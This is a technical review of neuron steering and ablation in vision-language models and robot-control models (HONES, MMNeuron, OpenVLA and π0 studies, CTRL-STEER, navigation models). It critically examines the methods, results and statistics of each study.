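A different approach is to look for neurons that are active mainly on one kind of input. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, compared five domains: everyday scenes, medical images, driving, satellite or aerial images, and documents. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active in each domain, rescaled the five frequencies to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

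H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅)

A neuron's entropy ranges from 0, if it is active in only one domain, to log 5 (about 1.61), if it is equally active in all five. The researchers labelled the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as domain-specific and disabled those belonging to each domain. The table shows scores on each domain's questions before and after they disabled its neurons in every part of the model.

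| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 74.9 → 73.5 | 66.1 → 68.6 |
| Medical | 34.4 → 34.5 | 28.1 → 30.9 |
| Driving | 20.6 → 24.2 | 20.6 → 18.0 |
| Satellite and aerial | 42.5 → 38.5 | 34.7 → 33.6 |
| Documents | 59.2 → 57.0 | 24.0 → 23.8 |

The largest loss was 4 points, and four of the ten scores rose. Yet the same edit changed LLaVA-NeXT's final internal vectors by up to 50% of their length. Huo and colleagues conclude that the models don't fully use domain-specific information. For steering, this means that a neuron's selectivity for a kind of image is a poor guide to whether correct answers depend on it.

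### Ranking neurons by what attention heads send them

*From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) presents HONES, a method that ranks neurons by how much they contribute to the correct answer and how much that contribution depends on the attention heads important to the task. The researchers argue that a neuron matters for a task if it turns information from those heads into support for the correct answer.

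They tested the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 12,000 photographs, each of which had human annotations for four tasks:

- Visual question answering (VQA), scored by accuracy.
- Reading the text inside a blue box drawn on the image (OCR), scored by how few characters the answer gets wrong.
- Captioning, scored by BLEU-4, which measures overlap in short word sequences with human captions.
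- Retrieval, in which the model says whether each of 50 captions fits the image, scored by how highly the correct caption ranks.

All four scores run from 0 to 1. The tasks share the same photographs, so differences between the neurons found for each task can't come from differences in the images. The researchers used 7,000 photographs to find neurons, 2,000 to learn multipliers and 3,000 for testing.

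HONES starts with the heads. It replaces the output of head h with the mean output of the other heads in its layer:

õ_h = (sum of the other heads' outputs) / (H − 1)

H is the number of heads in the layer. The head's importance, S_h, is the average fall in the task score. Replacing the output with a mean disturbs the model less than setting it to zero, because the later layers still receive a fairly typical vector. Wang and colleagues selected the 30 most important heads in LLaVA and the 25 most important in Qwen, because disabling more did little further damage.

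The next step measures what each neuron writes towards the correct answer y:

cᵢ = aᵢ (vᵢ · u_y)

The vector u_y is the sum of the vectors of the answer's tokens, rescaled to length 1. For captions, rarer tokens count for more, so "boat" influences the sum more than "the". The formula is close to the score used by Pan and colleagues, but it uses the correct answer instead of the word the model is about to produce.

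HONES then disturbs each important head in turn and recalculates the contribution, written cᵢ⁽ʰ⁾. The neuron's importance is the average fall, weighted by the importance of the heads:

Iᵢ = Σₕ wₕ × average of max(0, cᵢ − cᵢ⁽ʰ⁾)

Each weight wₕ is S_h divided by the total importance of the selected heads. For the task's set, the researchers select the 1% of neurons with the highest Iᵢ across all layers, which is about 3,500 neurons in LLaVA's language model.

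### A worked example

Suppose a task has two important heads. Replacing head A lowers the task score by 0.06 and replacing head B lowers it by 0.02, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The table shows three neurons on one question.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vᵢ · u_y | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Normal activation | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Normal contribution | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Contribution with A disturbed | 0.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
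| Contribution with B disturbed | 1.5 | 2.4 | −1.0 |
| Importance | 1.25 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Neuron 1's importance is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25. Neuron 2 contributes the most to the correct answer, but it ranks last because it would contribute nearly as much without the heads. A neuron like this might make a common answer, such as "yes", more likely whatever the image shows.

Neuron 3 ranks high even though it reduces support for the correct answer. Disturbing head A strengthens this effect, which appears in the formula as a fall in the neuron's contribution. Doubling neuron 3 would directly reduce support for the correct answer, so a high importance score doesn't mean that an experimenter should amplify the neuron.

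The formula also misses neurons that act before the important heads. Replacing a head's output affects only the feed-forward block in its own layer and the layers after it, so an earlier neuron's contribution doesn't change. The contribution is also measured only at the last input position, where the model produces its next word. A neuron that processes image patches for later heads to use can therefore score zero even if the answer depends on it. Wang and colleagues found most of the important neurons in the middle and later layers, which may be partly due to how the score works.

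### Disabling the top 1%

To test the ranking, the researchers disabled the top 1% of neurons for each task and measured how much the model's score fell on the test photographs. They did the same for neurons chosen in other ways. The table gives the drop as a percentage of each task's original score, averaged over the four tasks.

| Neurons disabled | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.38% | 21.91% |
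| Highest average activation | 8.89% | 12.02% |
| Most often active | 7.72% | 7.53% |
| HONES with random heads | 6.88% | 11.56% |
| HONES without heads | 5.33% | 8.21% |
| Random | 1.21% | 1.97% |

Removing a random 1% of neurons has little effect on either model, so the large losses come from which neurons HONES selects. The heads account for much of the difference, since the average loss was far smaller when the researchers left them out or chose them at random.

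The losses varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on VQA fell from 0.652 to 0.474 in LLaVA and from 0.675 to 0.429 in Qwen, while the retrieval scores fell by only 7.43% and 5.35%. In the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the average loss over the four tasks was 19.31%, compared with 1.24% for random neurons.

The researchers compared HONES with four more elaborate methods only on VQA. The best of the four was QRNCA, a gradient-based method. Removing the neurons it found lowered performance by 20.80% in LLaVA and 24.50% in Qwen, compared with 27.30% and 36.50% for the neurons HONES found. HONES took 8.3 seconds per question to rank neurons in LLaVA, while QRNCA took 46.5 seconds.

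One of the weaker baselines is meant to represent the entropy method of Huo and colleagues, but it selects neurons with the highest entropy in their on-off pattern, whereas the original selects those with the lowest entropy across domains. Its small losses are therefore little evidence about the original method. That baseline and the two based on activation also have the same OCR losses in both models, to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Correcting one task's figure would be unlikely to close the gap with HONES, because the reported average covers four tasks.

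### Neurons shared between tasks

Most of the selected neurons were important for only one task, but the shared ones often mattered more. Wang and colleagues sorted the neurons into 15 groups by which of the four tasks they were selected for, then disabled one group at a time. In Qwen, disabling the neurons shared only by VQA and retrieval reduced VQA performance by 26.01%, compared with 14.80% for those specific to VQA. For every task in both models, the most damaging shared group included neurons selected for VQA. The group shared by all four tasks was never the most damaging one.

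A random set of the same size as the most damaging shared group caused a much smaller loss, at most 2.25% on any task, so the group's size doesn't explain its effect.

Which neuron group matters most for captioning also depends on the photographs. Every image in the dataset contains annotated text, and disabling the group shared with both VQA and OCR harmed captioning most. Covering the text in the images reduced the drop in LLaVA's captioning performance from disabling that group from 14.30% to 4.37%. The drop from disabling the group shared only with VQA rose from 5.00% to 11.00%. Improving captions of photographs without text might therefore require selecting different neurons.

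The researchers report the same pattern of sharing on other datasets, but the supporting table seems unreliable. Its largest losses for the four tasks (36.50%, 21.00%, 24.80% and 5.35%) exactly match Qwen's losses on the original photographs when the researchers disabled the whole top 1%.

### Learning one multiplier for each neuron

To steer a model, HONES multiplies each chosen activation by a learned factor:

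ãᵢ = λᵢ aᵢ

Wang and colleagues scaled only some of the neurons in each task's most damaging shared group, not the whole top 1%. They learned a separate set of factors for each task from the 2,000 photographs set aside for this purpose, by minimizing

task loss + β × KL(p ‖ p_λ)

The task loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the steered model's next-word probabilities, p_λ, have moved from the original ones, p:

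KL(p ‖ p_λ) = Σ_w p(w) log [p(w) / p_λ(w)]

Suppose the model must choose between "cat", the correct answer, and "dog", and originally gives "cat" a probability of 0.60. With β set to 1, three possible outcomes have these losses:

| Steered probability of "cat" | Task loss | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

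The best value would be 0.95 or higher if only the task loss counted. With the penalty, it is 0.80, because moving further from the original probabilities would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the task loss.

Applying a fixed multiplier λᵢ to a neuron has the same effect as multiplying its output vector by λᵢ, so learning the multipliers is a very restricted form of fine-tuning in which each neuron keeps its direction. The researchers also tried LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices. They say it was not competitive with so little training data but don't report its scores.

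### How much the multipliers helped

The table gives the average of the four task scores on the 3,000 test photographs. All the steered versions change the same number of neurons.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.5723 | 0.6259 |
| Double every selected neuron | 0.5773 | 0.6291 |
| Best single multiplier | 0.5870 | 0.6311 |
| Learned multipliers, random neurons | 0.5718 | 0.6253 |
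| Learned multipliers, no KL penalty | 0.5780 | 0.6281 |
| Learned multipliers with KL penalty (HONES) | 0.5946 | 0.6403 |

HONES raised the average score by 0.0223 in LLaVA (3.9% of the original score) and by 0.0144 in Qwen (2.3%). Learning multipliers for random neurons gave no improvement, so the choice of neurons matters for steering as well as for disabling.

A single multiplier, chosen on the 2,000 training photographs and applied to every selected neuron, achieved about two-thirds of the gain from separate multipliers in LLaVA and about a third in Qwen. Unlike a single multiplier, separate multipliers can strengthen some neurons and weaken others, which would help with cases such as neuron 3 in the worked example.

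Without the KL penalty, learned multipliers did worse than the best single multiplier in both models. They probably overfitted, because even thousands of training examples can be too few to set many separate multipliers reliably. The penalty limits how far the multipliers can change the model to fit those examples.

Wang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for LLaVA's gains on all four tasks, but these don't fit the accompanying figures. For VQA, the average gain over 1,000 random resamples was 2.15 points with a standard deviation of 1.00, which implies a p-value of about 0.03 if the gains are roughly normally distributed. However, each resample contained only 500 examples. With all 3,000, the standard deviation would be about 0.4 points, so the improvement over the unsteered model is probably real.

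The multipliers are trained on reference answers, so the improvement could come from the model recognizing more in an image or from it matching the expected wording. BLEU-4 scores are higher for captions that use the same phrases as the human ones. LLaVA's captioning score had the largest relative gain of the four, rising from 0.1285 to 0.1407, but nobody has checked whether people find the steered captions more accurate.

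### Why a large loss does not imply a large gain

The next table compares the loss from disabling the shared group whose removal lowers the score most with the gain from scaling neurons in that group. Both are percentages of the original score. The comparison is approximate because the researchers scaled only part of each group.

| Task | LLaVA: loss | LLaVA: gain | Qwen: loss | Qwen: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
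| VQA | 10.7% | 3.3% | 26.0% | 2.3% |
| OCR | 9.8% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| Captioning | 14.3% | 9.5% | 16.1% | 4.2% |
| Retrieval | 6.3% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 1.2% |

The gain was smaller than the loss in every case. In Qwen, the neurons whose removal reduced VQA performance the most produced one of the smallest gains when scaled.

One reason is that disabling neurons mostly affects answers that were right, while amplifying them can raise accuracy only by correcting answers that were wrong. For three pictures of cats, the table shows how much the selected neurons and the rest of the model each add to an answer's score, and which answer scores highest.

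| Picture | Selected neurons | Rest of the model | Normal answer | Neurons disabled | Neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat +2 | dog +1 | cat | dog | cat |
| B | dog +2 | cat +1 | dog | cat | dog |
| C | cat +1 | dog +1.5 | dog | dog | cat |

Doubling the neurons' activations makes the model more confident about picture A, which it already got right. On picture B, the neurons support the wrong answer, so doubling them makes the mistake worse. Doubling corrects the answer only on picture C, where the neurons support the right answer but are normally too weak. If 65 of 100 pictures are like A, 30 like B and 5 like C, accuracy is normally 65%. It falls to 30% with the neurons disabled and rises to 70% with them doubled.

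Training is another reason. A multiplier only rescales a neuron's output vector, and training has already adjusted that vector's length. If the model were fully optimized, small changes to the length would not improve performance on the training data. Multipliers can still help when a task differs from that data or when training left room for improvement. Setting an activation to zero is a much larger change, and it removes information that later layers were trained to use.

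HONES is also limited by its selection rule, which chooses neurons whose contribution falls when a head fails. It doesn't test whether increasing that contribution would help, so the same list of neurons can be accurate for a masking test but only moderately useful for steering.

### New datasets

Wang and colleagues also tested multipliers on three other datasets: GQA for question answering, TextVQA for questions about text in images, and Flickr30k for captioning and retrieval. They scaled the same neurons throughout. In one version they reused the multipliers learned on the original photographs, and in another they learned new ones from 20% of the new data and tested on the remaining 80%.

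| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.510 | 0.570 |
| Original multipliers | 0.515 | 0.573 |
| New multipliers, random neurons | 0.510 | 0.570 |
| New multipliers, same neurons | 0.526 | 0.579 |

The original multipliers improved all four scores in both models, but the average gain was at most about a quarter of the gain on the original photographs. Learning new multipliers recovered well over half of the original gain. The selected neurons therefore seem useful beyond the original dataset, while the best multipliers depend more on the particular images and questions. Getting most of the benefit on a new dataset would require labelled examples from it.

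### Effects on other tasks

The steering experiments test each set of multipliers only on the task it was learned for or on the matching task in a new dataset, so they don't show whether it harms performance on the other three tasks. The appendix says that scaling only a subset of neurons "reduces unintended cross-task interference", but it reports no measurements of this. Because each task has its own multipliers, LLaVA's average of 0.5946 combines results from four separately steered versions of the model, and no single set of multipliers is known to reach it.

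The method probably causes some interference between tasks because it scales neurons they share. In both models, VQA and retrieval use the same shared group with separately learned multipliers, and values that suit one task may not suit the other. The masking tests also show that neurons specific to one task can impair another. Disabling the OCR-specific neurons in Qwen improved VQA performance by 3.4%, and disabling the retrieval-specific neurons in LLaVA improved captioning by 2.7%. Amplifying such neurons could make the other task worse.

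The KL penalty gives other tasks only limited protection, because HONES calculates it on examples of the task being improved. When that task is VQA, for example, the penalty keeps the steered model close to the original on VQA questions, but the multipliers could still change how the model writes captions. HONES also does not explicitly penalize lost capabilities when it chooses multipliers. Running each task with the multipliers learned for the other three would measure this interference directly, without new data or training.

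## Changing how a robot moves

An edit that slightly alters each movement in a long series can make a robot miss the object it is reaching for, whereas a description of a picture can contain a small error and still be useful. Experiments on vision-language-action models (VLAs) therefore need to measure both whether the movement changed as intended and whether the robot still finished its task. The 2025 study that introduced neuron steering for these models reports only the change in movement.

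### Movements as tokens

A language model writes text by choosing one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. To make such a model control a robot, developers reassign a small set of rarely used tokens to movements. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this scheme in OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. OpenVLA writes each movement as seven tokens, which stand for three changes of position, three rotations and the state of the gripper. Each token is chosen from a set of 256, each of which covers a narrow range of values.

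Suppose a change of position can run from −1 to 1. Each of the 256 ranges is then about 0.0078 wide (2/256), and a movement of 0.30 falls in the 167th. The model outputs the token for that range, and the robot's software converts it back into a number. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the model outputs seven more tokens. An error in one movement changes the next picture, so errors can build up.

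Some VLAs output movements differently. π0-FAST also outputs tokens, but it predicts a sequence of several movements at once. π0.5 has a separate component, called an action expert, that produces the movements as continuous numbers.

### Finding neurons for "fast" and "slow"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered native neurons in OpenVLA and π0-FAST. They chose native neurons over SAE neurons because training an SAE takes a lot of data, and robot data is expensive to collect. Their method has three steps:

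1. Project each neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary, which gives every token a score, and list the highest-scoring tokens.
2. Group neurons whose top tokens share a meaning, such as "fast", "slow", "up" or "low".
3. Clamp every neuron in the group to the same value, α, while the robot runs.

The researchers formed some groups of neurons by hand and others automatically. For the automatic groups, they averaged the vectors of each neuron's top five tokens, giving more weight to higher-scoring tokens, and clustered neurons with similar averages. They then picked the cluster closest to the word they wanted, such as "up".

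The method relies on the neurons keeping their word meanings after the model has learned to output only movements. To check this, the researchers sampled 10 neurons from each of the 18 layers in a π0 model and in PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built from. They looked for a pattern shared by at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens, and found such patterns at similar rates in both models. Tokens for movements appeared among the top tokens in every layer, most often in the last.

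Clamping a "fast" neuron directly raises the score of the word "fast", which the robot model never outputs. The neuron can change the movement in two ways. Later layers may respond to "fast" in the residual stream and adjust their own output, or the neuron's output vector may also directly raise the scores of some movement tokens. The published lists include two neurons of the second kind, one "slow" and one "fast", each with several movement tokens in its top 10. A change in speed therefore doesn't prove that the model used the concept of speed.

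### Simulated arms

The simulation used LIBERO-Long, ten household tasks that each need several actions in sequence. Häon and colleagues built "fast" and "slow" groups of 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA, clamped them to each of six values between 2 and 20, and ran each setting ten times per task. On average, the gripper moved 27.73% further with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. The largest difference in any setting was 148.54%.

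The effect did not always go in the same direction. Effect sizes, calculated as the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data, ranged from −0.091 to 1.419. A negative value means that the "slow" group moved the arm slightly further. The researchers also report p-values below 0.001 for all ten matched comparisons, which is surprising for an effect as small as 0.091. In a standard paired test, an effect of that size would need about 1,300 pairs to produce such a low p-value, and ten runs of ten tasks give only 100. The researchers may have counted every step of a run as a separate observation, although neighbouring steps are not independent, or they may have calculated the effect size in a way that ignores the pairing.

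Comparing "fast" with "slow" doesn't show which group caused the difference. The average would be the same if the "fast" neurons did nothing and the "slow" neurons slowed the arm. The comparison also doesn't include a group of random neurons.

A second experiment tested where in the network to intervene. The researchers selected "up" neurons from the first half of the layers, the second half, or all layers, and measured how far the gripper moved along the Y axis.

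| Layers searched for "up" neurons | Average movement |
|---|---|
| First half | 0.007 |
| Second half | 0.086 |
| All | 0.098 |

The later neurons had most of the effect, and the difference between changing neurons in the second half of the layers and in all layers was negligible (an effect size of −0.062). Depth may not be the whole reason, because each search selected a different group of neurons, and the early ones may match the word "up" less well. Comparing groups that match equally well could separate the two explanations. The paper also doesn't specify whether the Y axis is vertical, which matters for a test of "up".

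### Tests on a physical arm

Häon and colleagues then tested π0-FAST on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. The model could not control their setup without further training, so they fine-tuned it on their own recordings. The two tasks were putting a toy penguin in a basket and putting a toy seal on a plate.

The training recordings already contained the variations that the researchers later tried to produce by steering. Of the 75 penguin recordings, 25 showed the arm carrying the toy low, 25 at a medium height and 25 high. The 120 seal recordings showed 40 slow, 40 medium and 40 fast movements. The instructions did not mention height or speed, so the training did not pair these variations with words for them. The tests therefore show whether steering neurons linked to a word can select among movements in the training recordings, but not whether it can produce new ones.

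For each concept, the researchers clamped the activations of six neurons to 10. They chose the neurons by counting keywords among each neuron's top tokens: "low" and "high" for height, "slow" and "safe" for slow movement, and "fast" and "risk" for fast movement. They compared steering with three alternatives: no intervention, the same clamp on six random neurons, and a changed prompt, such as "low place penguin in basket". They used ten runs for each.

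| Test | Steering down ("low" or "slow") | Steering up ("high" or "fast") | Random neurons | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest point of the gripper | Lowest of all conditions | Close to no intervention | Close to no intervention | Weaker effect than steering |
| Average movement per step | Slowest of all conditions | Close to no intervention | Close to no intervention | Weaker effect than steering |

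Steering worked in only one direction for each concept. The researchers suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. The comparison with random neurons supports the choice of neurons, but the researchers used the same random group of six throughout, and another group might have behaved differently. Three of the six neurons in the "slow" group have top tokens related to "safe", not "slow", so it is unclear which meaning slowed the arm.

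The speed test has a further limit. At every step, the researchers calculated the next movement under each condition but carried out only the unsteered one, so that they could compare all the conditions on identical camera images. The "slow" neurons therefore shortened only predicted movements along the unsteered model's path. If the robot had actually moved more slowly, its camera would have recorded different images, and its later movements might have differed too.

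The changed prompts were also a weak baseline. Every penguin recording had the same instruction, so fine-tuning did not teach the model to connect words with height, and "low place penguin in basket" is not a natural sentence. VLAs may also respond weakly to instructions in general. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave a version of OpenVLA an empty instruction. On one group of LIBERO tasks it still succeeded 96.0% of the time, compared with 99.2% normally, presumably because the scene made the task obvious. On another group its success rate fell from 98.8% to 12.0%. *ReSteer* (2026) reports that three VLAs with success rates above 90% on single tasks did not respond reliably when the instruction changed partway through. Its "steerability score" measures this response and does not involve changing the model's neurons.

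Häon and colleagues do not report how often the steered models completed their tasks, either in simulation or on the robot arm. A run in which the gripper stayed low but dropped the penguin would therefore count as evidence for the effect of the "low" neurons. The speed test could not measure the steered models' success because the robot always followed the unsteered model.

### Adjusting the strength during a task

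Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured task success as well as movement. They argue that a fixed steering strength works poorly for robots because the right strength changes during a task. For example, an arm can travel high while carrying a mug but has to come down to put it in a microwave.

Their method, CTRL-STEER, measures the arm's height or speed at every step and recalculates the strength. They selected neurons in OpenVLA whose top tokens matched "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" or "backward", removed those with mixed meanings by hand, and kept ten. The simpler of their two controllers uses the error eₜ, the target value minus the current one:

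αₜ = 4.0 eₜ + 0.5 (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ) + 1.0 (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

This is a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller, a standard engineering tool. The first term responds to the current error, the second grows if the error persists, and the third responds to how quickly the error is changing. The controller gives all ten neurons the same strength and limits it to between 0 and 20. The target height was twice the arm's starting height, and the target speed was 30 cm/s, faster than the unsteered arm ever moved.

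The second controller is a small network that sets a separate strength for each neuron. It learns from a reward that combines height or speed with success at the task, a method called reinforcement learning. Babu and colleagues trained one network for each task, starting from the strengths the PID controller had used.

They tested OpenVLA on four groups of ten LIBERO tasks, with 20 runs per task. The table shows their results, averaged over the four groups. The fixed strengths represent the approach of Häon and colleagues.

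| Steering | Average height | Success, height test | Average speed | Success, speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Fixed at 5 | 0.79 m | 70.8% | 14.4 cm/s | 71.6% |
| Fixed at 10 | 0.79 m | 71.3% | 14.1 cm/s | 57.9% |
| Fixed at 20 | 0.76 m | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 0.79 m | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.79 m | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

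Steering at a fixed strength of 20 reduced the success rate in the speed test to almost zero. Both controllers avoided that loss, but they left height and speed almost the same as without steering, so these results don't show that they achieved the intended change.

Babu and colleagues prefer measures other than average height and speed, because an arm spends much of a task grasping objects near the table, which lowers both averages. Their measures lead to the same conclusion for the controllers. For speed, they use how much the arm exceeds 20 cm/s when it is moving fast. This excess averaged 3.0 cm/s both without steering and with either controller. For height, they add up how far the arm rises above a threshold over the whole run. This total was 96.2 without steering, 97.7 with the PID controller and 96.1 with reinforcement learning.

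The total for height is also flawed because it grows with the length of the run, and a failed run usually continues until time runs out. When the researchers steered another VLA, X-VLA, at a fixed strength of 20, the total rose from 161.6 to 626.7 while success fell from 59% to 25%. The arm's average height also fell, from 1.041 to 1.020 m, so the larger total probably reflects longer runs more than higher movement.

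The PID controller may have had so little effect because its steering strength was too low. The researchers probably measured the speed error in metres per second. In centimetres per second, an arm moving at 14 cm/s would have an error of 16, so the first term of the PID formula alone would be 64 and the strength would stay at its limit of 20. A fixed strength of 20 almost always failed, yet the PID controller succeeded 72.5% of the time. In metres per second, the first term is 0.64. If the second term covers 20 steps, the paper's control horizon, it adds about 1.6. The total of about 2.2 is less than half of the weakest fixed strength in the table, which itself had almost no effect.

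The choice of neurons may also matter. If the ten neurons include some for "up" and some for "down", raising them all together has no clear upward effect on the arm. The reinforcement learning controller can set them separately, which may explain its higher success rate. But its reward included success on the same tasks that the researchers later tested, so it may have learned to correct the model's mistakes instead of speeding up the arm. The learned multipliers for question answering similarly improved a task score without inserting any concept.

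Results from BridgeData V2, a different collection of tasks, are more favourable.

| Steering | Average speed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 cm/s | 40.0% |
| Fixed at 20 | 25.2 cm/s | 14.9% |
| PID controller | 18.9 cm/s | 45.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.4 cm/s | 48.9% |

On the smaller of the researchers' two sets of tests, the reinforcement learning controller increased speed by 26% and success by almost 9 points. A fixed steering strength increased speed by 49% but caused most runs to fail. The researchers set out to improve this trade-off between speed and success.

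The fixed-strength results also suggest that some of the extra movement credited to the "fast" groups in the earlier simulation could have come from an arm that was no longer doing its task. Häon and colleagues included a strength of 20 in their average. Babu and colleagues used the same model and one of the same groups of tasks, and on those tasks they found that a strength of 20 left success at 10% in the height test and 1.5% in the speed test. The two teams may have clamped different neurons, though.

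### Steering a robot that navigates

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) applied two kinds of steering to models that guide a robot through a building. These models receive camera images and an instruction such as "go down the stairs and turn right", and choose whether to move forward, turn or stop.

DualVLN writes arrow symbols and passes information to a second network that plans the path. Neurons whose top 20 tokens included words such as "forward" or "left" remained after fine-tuning, even though the model no longer used most of those words in its output. The researchers clamped these native neurons, setting those for one direction to 10 and those for the opposing direction to −10, and counted how often the robot made each movement.

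| Movement | "Forward" neurons raised, "turn" neurons lowered | "Left" neurons raised, "right" neurons lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Moving forward | +3.2% | +0.8% |
| Turning left | −19.3% | +7.8% |
| Turning right | −0.8% | −3.0% |

All the target movements changed in the intended direction, but unevenly. Lowering the activity of the "turn" neurons greatly reduced left turns and barely affected right turns. The test covered only five episodes, so a few unusual routes could account for some of the differences. The researchers didn't compare these results with the effect of changing random neurons, or report whether the robot still reached its destination.

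The researchers used added directions for a different purpose on another model, AwareVLN, which can either write out its reasoning before it moves or choose a movement straight away. When they replaced its usual camera with a fisheye camera mounted lower, the share of decisions with written reasoning fell from 12% to 3%. They calculated the difference between the model's mean activity when it reasoned and when it acted directly, then added a multiple of this vector at one layer as the model produced its first token.

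| Multiple added | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with reasoning, difference in means | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Decisions with reasoning, random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The effect grew steadily with strength, and the random vectors had no effect. This is much clearer control than the neuron test produced, but the two results don't show which method is better, because one experiment was meant to change a physical movement and the other was meant to make a model begin its answer in a way it already sometimes used. A fair comparison would use both methods to steer the same model towards the same goal.

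Makowski and colleagues also tested the added vector on a real robot. An operator let the robot try each route without steering, then switched steering on if it went wrong or got stuck. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. These figures are consistent with 43 trials, in which the robot succeeded 16 times without steering and in 16 of the other 27 after steering was switched on.

The design makes the gain hard to interpret. Steering began only after a failure, so it could add successes but never remove any. Each rescue also gave the robot a second chance at a moment a person chose. Some of the 27 failures might have ended in success if the operator had let the robot continue without steering, or had added a random vector. Running those two controls would show how much of the gain came from the added reasoning.

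### Sparse autoencoders in robot models

Several teams began training SAEs on VLAs in 2026. Jin and colleagues first measured how a robot behaves when an SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activity, without any steering. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO groups.

| Part of the model | Layer | Variance explained | Success without SAE | Success with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
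| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, vision and language | Four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5, action expert | Four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

An SAE that explained 99.9% of the variance stopped OpenVLA from completing any task. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model's use of movement tokens, because a small error can make it choose a neighbouring token, and the errors build up over many steps. The arm often ended up almost motionless and stayed that way because the camera image stopped changing. π0.5 instead outputs continuous numbers, so a small error in its activity produces only a small error in its movement.

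Grant and colleagues confirm the failure in OpenVLA, where inserting an SAE reduced success to zero at every layer except the last. In π0.5, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when their SAE worked on an average over the 50 positions that represent upcoming movements, instead of on each position separately. The SAE that used the average still explained more than 95% of the variance.

When steering, Jin and colleagues added the reconstruction error back, which avoids this problem. They then looked for SAE neurons tied to events such as grasping or releasing an object. To do this, they found points where the gripper's path bends, grouped similar points from different runs, and ranked SAE neurons by how sharply their activation changed around them. In OpenVLA, ablating one of the top five neurons reduced success by 19.2 points on average, while ablating random neurons made almost no difference.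 Ranking neurons by average activation found less important ones, whose ablation reduced success by about 4 points.

In π0.5, ablating one highly ranked neuron in the action expert usually reduced success from 96.4% to almost zero, while ablating single neurons in the vision and language part barely affected it. Success fell by nearly the same amount on tasks that the researchers had not used to select the neurons. These action expert neurons seem to support movement in general, so their importance doesn't make them useful for changing one aspect of it.

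Scaling gave better evidence of control because the researchers measured both movement and task success. They multiplied the activations of 12 neurons in the action expert, six for each of two bowl-lifting tasks. Multiplying one neuron's activation by 1.5 raised the highest point of the lift by 6.1 cm, and the robot completed all 30 runs. Doing the same to another neuron raised it by 7.2 cm, and the robot completed all 20 runs.

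The evidence for choosing such neurons in advance is weaker, because one of the two came from the random sample rather than the ranking. The researchers also picked out both after seeing the results for all 12, so the gains may be smaller in new runs. The strength of the change has to be chosen carefully too. When the researchers gradually suppressed highly ranked neurons on another group of tasks, success fell from normal to almost zero over a narrow range of multipliers.

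Jin and colleagues also retested the method of Häon and colleagues on a physical arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 to approach red or yellow bags of chips, then gave it the neutral instruction "Approach the chips" and steered six native neurons associated with one of the colours. The results overlapped with those for random vectors, and naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect. Steering neurons had previously worked better than prompting, but differences between the tests could explain the reversal. Colour determines the arm's destination, whereas the earlier tests concerned the height and speed of its movement. The instructions in this task named the colours, while those for the penguin never mentioned height. The steered neurons were also in the part of π0.5 that barely responded to single ablations.

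Steering towards an object is also difficult because a robot may have learned where the object usually stands instead of what it looks like. Grant and colleagues recorded the activity in π0.5's action expert during one task and copied it into the model during another task in a different scene. The arm followed the path of the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In a test with a physical arm, they moved the original object 10 to 15 cm after making the recording. In all 50 runs, the gripper closed at the object's old position, whether or not a block was there.

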